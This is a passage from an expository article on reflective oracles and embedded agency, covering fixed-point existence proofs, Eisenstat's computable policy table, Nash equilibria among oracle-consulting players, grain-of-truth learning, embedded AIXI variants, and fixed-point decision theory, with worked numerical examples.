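M can't produce a contradiction by calling the oracle more often. If it calls the oracle twice and outputs 0 only when both answers are 1, it outputs 1 with probability 1 − q², and q = √(1/2), about 0.71, satisfies the conditions. A machine's chance of each output within a given number of steps changes continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities, so M can't create the sudden reversal that a contradiction would require.

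An oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all machines at once. To prove that one exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem due to Kakutani, in an infinite-dimensional form. Kakutani's theorem concerns maps that assign a whole set of values to each point, and a fixed point is a point that belongs to its own set. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Consider every way of assigning two kinds of numbers between 0 and 1: an answer probability to each query, and an estimated probability of outputting 1 to each machine.
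2. Given such an assignment, revise the answers. The new answer to (M, p) is 1 if the estimate for M is above p and 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, every answer probability is permitted.
3. Revise the estimates by looking one step ahead. If M's first step is a coin flip, for example, the new estimate for M is the average of the estimates for the two states that can follow. For an oracle call, the average uses the answer probabilities as weights.
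4. Each assignment now has a set of permitted revisions. These sets meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so some assignment is a permitted revision of itself. Its answer probabilities define a reflective oracle.

The theorem applies because step 2 permits any value from 0 to 1 at p. A rule that permitted only one answer there would jump between 0 and 1, and a function with a jump may have no fixed point.

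### Eisenstat's positive answer

In November 2017, Eisenstat used reflective oracles to answer a computable version of Garrabrant's question. The agents are the natural numbers, which encode machines that can consult a fixed reflective oracle O. A policy g is computable with O if some such machine halts with probability 1 on every input n, and outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise. The machine doesn't need to calculate g(n) as a number.

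As in ordinary computability, the obstacle is that a list of all machines includes some that may never halt. Eisenstat removes it with a procedure that converts any machine M into a machine τ(M) that halts with probability 1. On each input, τ(M) is at least as likely as M to output 0, and likewise for 1. So if M always outputs 0 or 1, τ(M) has the same output probabilities.

The procedure narrows down M's probability of outputting 1. At each stage, it asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds the midpoint of the current interval and flips a fair coin. On heads, it stops and outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it continues with the upper half if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise outputs 0, the first stages are:

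| Stage | Interval | Midpoint | Oracle's answer | Chance of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.6875 | 1 | 1/16 |

Stages 1, 3 and 4 contribute 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875 to the probability of outputting 1, and the later stages bring the total to 0.7. If M may run forever, the oracle's answers determine how τ(M) divides the missing probability between 0 and 1. The procedure does not determine whether M halts.

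Let E(a, x) be the probability that τ(a) outputs 1 on input x. This table is computable with O, and every policy computable with O appears as a row, so it is a representing table with values in [0, 1]. The policy that outputs 1 on input x with probability 1 − E(x, x) is also computable with O, so it has some row a. Then E(a, a) = 1 − E(a, a), so E(a, a) = 1/2. An interpreter for ordinary programs avoids the contradiction by running forever at the corresponding entry, but here every entry is a genuine probability.

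The ubiquitous version also has a positive answer. Let g be any recipe, computable with O, that assigns a policy to each machine. By the recursion theorem, some machine a carries out the policy g(a). This machine always halts, so converting it with τ doesn't change its output probabilities, and row a is g(a). The true FairBot therefore exists: given the code of an opponent x, it runs τ(x) on FairBot's own code and copies the output. Against a copy of itself, its probability of cooperating depends on which reflective oracle the machines use.

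Eisenstat's construction leaves the topological questions open, but he considered it equally satisfying as a model of agents that reason about each other. He also derived Brouwer's theorem from it. Given a continuous function h on several probabilities, he takes an ordinary oracle that makes h computable, then adds a reflective oracle for machines with access to the ordinary one. Applying h along the diagonal of the new table and finding the matching row gives a fixed point of h, as in Lawvere's proof. Eisenstat notes that the derivation is circular, because the existence of the reflective oracle depends on Kakutani's theorem, which includes Brouwer's.

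Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, obtained a similar table in a different setting. They constructed a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which a list numbered by the natural numbers contains every real number. Another such list contains every infinite sequence of numbers in [0, 1], so all functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1] appear as rows of one table. In this topos, Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's. Cantor's argument fails because they built the topos from a sequence, discovered by Joseph Miller, that already contains every number in [0, 1] that a single program can compute from every representation of the sequence. The principle that every statement is either true or false fails in the topos, so the result doesn't provide the ordinary topological space that Garrabrant asked for.

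### Players that consult the same oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the world. Game theorists usually treat players as separate from the rest of the world. In the model with reflective oracles, the world is one machine, and the players are machines that it runs.

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, decides by asking the oracle a single question. Let u(0) and u(1) be the payoffs of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1, found by running the world with that action in place of the agent's own output. Let D be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

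(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2 and outputs the answer. The oracle must answer with the number of the action that has the higher expected payoff, if one does. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which become 1 and 0.75 on the payoff scale. Then D outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent takes action 0.

The agent never uses a proof about its own choice, so the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem can't mislead it. It follows causal decision theory, so it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

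The world can contain other agents of the same kind. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if they match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Let h₁ and h₂ be their probabilities of showing heads, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0:

- For player 1, heads earns h₂ and tails earns 1 − h₂. The oracle therefore has to answer "heads" if h₂ is above 1/2 and "tails" if it is below.
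- For player 2, heads earns 1 − h₁ and tails earns h₁. The oracle therefore has to answer "heads" if h₁ is below 1/2 and "tails" if it is above.

The only consistent solution is h₁ = h₂ = 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every finite game with two actions per player, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the reflection conditions for the players' questions. The method extends to games with more actions. Every Nash equilibrium also has some reflective oracle that leads the players to it, so if a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. The model explains how players can predict one another consistently, but not how they would settle on one equilibrium without a shared oracle.

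### Learning about opponents that are also learning

In 1993, the economists Kalai and Lehrer studied players who don't know each other's strategies. The players meet repeatedly, update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and always take the action that looks best. Kalai and Lehrer proved that these players learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth.

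The condition is hard to meet, because the best reply to a set of possible strategies often lies outside that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The set contains one strategy for each t, which cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best reply of the same form. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, the best reply may no longer be in the set.

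Reflective oracles provide a much larger set. Leike and colleagues consider all strategies that machines with a particular reflective oracle can carry out. This set contains every computable strategy, as well as best replies for players whose beliefs cover the whole set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that Leike and colleagues had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

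A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are playing. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads, so the second player wins only a third of the time. Each is nearly certain that breaking the pattern would mean earning nothing from then on, so neither tries anything else or discovers the mistake. Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player who uses it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. When all players do this, their strategies approach a Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game.

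### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Hutter, considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. It can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable. A version with a reflective oracle can consider environments that contain agents like itself, since the agent and its possible environments are all machines with access to the same oracle.

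*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a simpler way of putting AIXI inside its own world, which is to let it predict its actions and observations as one sequence. The paper shows that this can fail badly in an environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably certain of this pattern. These sequences are not computable, and the paper doesn't show that the agent would ever choose one. The version with a reflective oracle avoids the problem because the agent's own behaviour is among the possibilities it considers.

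*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. These agents can treat their own actions as evidence about what similar reasoners will do. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns probability c to the other player making the same choice as it does. With the payoffs used earlier, it expects 3c − 1 from cooperating and 3(1 − c) from defecting, so it cooperates if c is above 2/3. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would defect for any c, because they hold the other player's action fixed.

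Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to others' choices. Whether the agents cooperate depends on those beliefs, so the result doesn't guarantee cooperation. A preference for simple hypotheses does make an agent somewhat more inclined to believe that the others are similar to it, because a world whose agents share a program has a shorter description than one whose agents are unrelated.

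All these constructions assume an oracle that no program can compute exactly, since a contrarian program would defeat any program that computed its answers. But Leike and colleagues show that one such oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce answers that converge to the oracle's, though it can never determine how close they are. The program assigns trial probabilities to the first k queries, runs the machines involved for k steps and checks for violations of the reflection conditions. It then refines the assignment and adds another query, backtracking whenever no extension passes the check.

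This is weaker than the halting oracle that Slepnev's proof-based agent needed, since no program can use reflective oracles in general to solve the halting problem. Wyeth and Hutter regard the result as an advantage over the original AIXI, which may be harder to compute exactly, but they call the agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation. All the agents must consult the same oracle, so agents that compute their own approximations are not guaranteed to agree if these converge to different oracles.

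### Choosing among several fixed points

Existence theorems don't determine which fixed point occurs. For two true FairBots, every cooperation probability is consistent, and the oracle's choice is arbitrary. An agent that could choose among these probabilities would pick full cooperation. Abram Demski's *FixDT* (2023) presents fixed-point decision theory, which is based on this idea. Demski credits the idea mainly to Garrabrant and Eisenstat.

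In FixDT, an agent doesn't start with fixed probabilities. It starts with a function f, where f(p) describes what would happen if the agent believed p. The agent then follows two rules:

1. It may adopt only a belief p with f(p) = p, so that holding the belief doesn't make it false.
2. Among these beliefs, it adopts the one with the highest expected payoff.

If f is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the first rule leaves at least one option (for beliefs about finitely many outcomes, say).

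For example, suppose a robot's motor starts with probability f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ when the robot believes it will start with probability x. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If a running motor is worth 10 and a stopped one is worth 0, these beliefs have expected payoffs of 0, 5 and 10. The robot therefore adopts the belief x = 1, and the motor starts. FixDT needs no separate list of actions, because an action is an event that depends on what the agent believes.

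Learning f is difficult because the robot sees only whether the motor starts, not what would have happened if it had believed something else. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, the correct f and a false one, k(x) = x/2. Their average has only one fixed point, 0, so the robot believes that the motor won't start, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the observation doesn't favour either one, and the robot never discovers that it could have started the motor. *FixDT* compares this to a known problem with using betting markets to make decisions. A trader can bet heavily that an option will turn out badly, which stops anyone from choosing it, and then get the money back because nobody tested the prediction.

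Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. With the correct f, a belief of 0.6 makes the motor start with probability 0.648, and a belief of 0.648 raises this to about 0.72. As the robot corrects its beliefs, those above 1/2 move towards 1 and those below 1/2 move towards 0, so 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points and 1/2 is a repelling one. An agent should be able to learn an attracting point, because observations near it support the hypotheses that push beliefs towards it, whereas observations near a repelling point count against that point.

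But the attracting fixed points may be the bad ones. *FixDT* gives the example of a news network whose forecasts of bank runs can cause runs. Each week, there are slightly more runs than the network forecast, so each honest correction raises the forecast and leads to still more runs. The network could deliberately forecast too few, but then its forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers could learn to adjust for the bias. Engineers could instead build motors that favour good outcomes, but such a motor would be making part of the decision.

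A reviewer of the post saw nothing wrong with limiting the agent to attracting points, and sketched a case where learning seems to work. An agent observes two switches and knows that it controls one of them, while the other is a fair coin. If it believes that the switch it controls will be on with probability x, that switch is on with probability

1/2 + ½∛(2x − 1).

At first, the agent gives equal weight to the two possibilities. For each switch, the average prediction has an attracting fixed point at about 0.68. If the agent adopts that belief about both, the switch it controls is on about 85% of the time and the other is on half the time. The agent can therefore tell them apart, and as it becomes more certain, its belief about the switch it controls moves towards 1. If the response uses (2x − 1)³ instead of the cube root, the only fixed point at the start is 1/2. Both switches are then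 on half the time, so the agent can't tell which one it controls.
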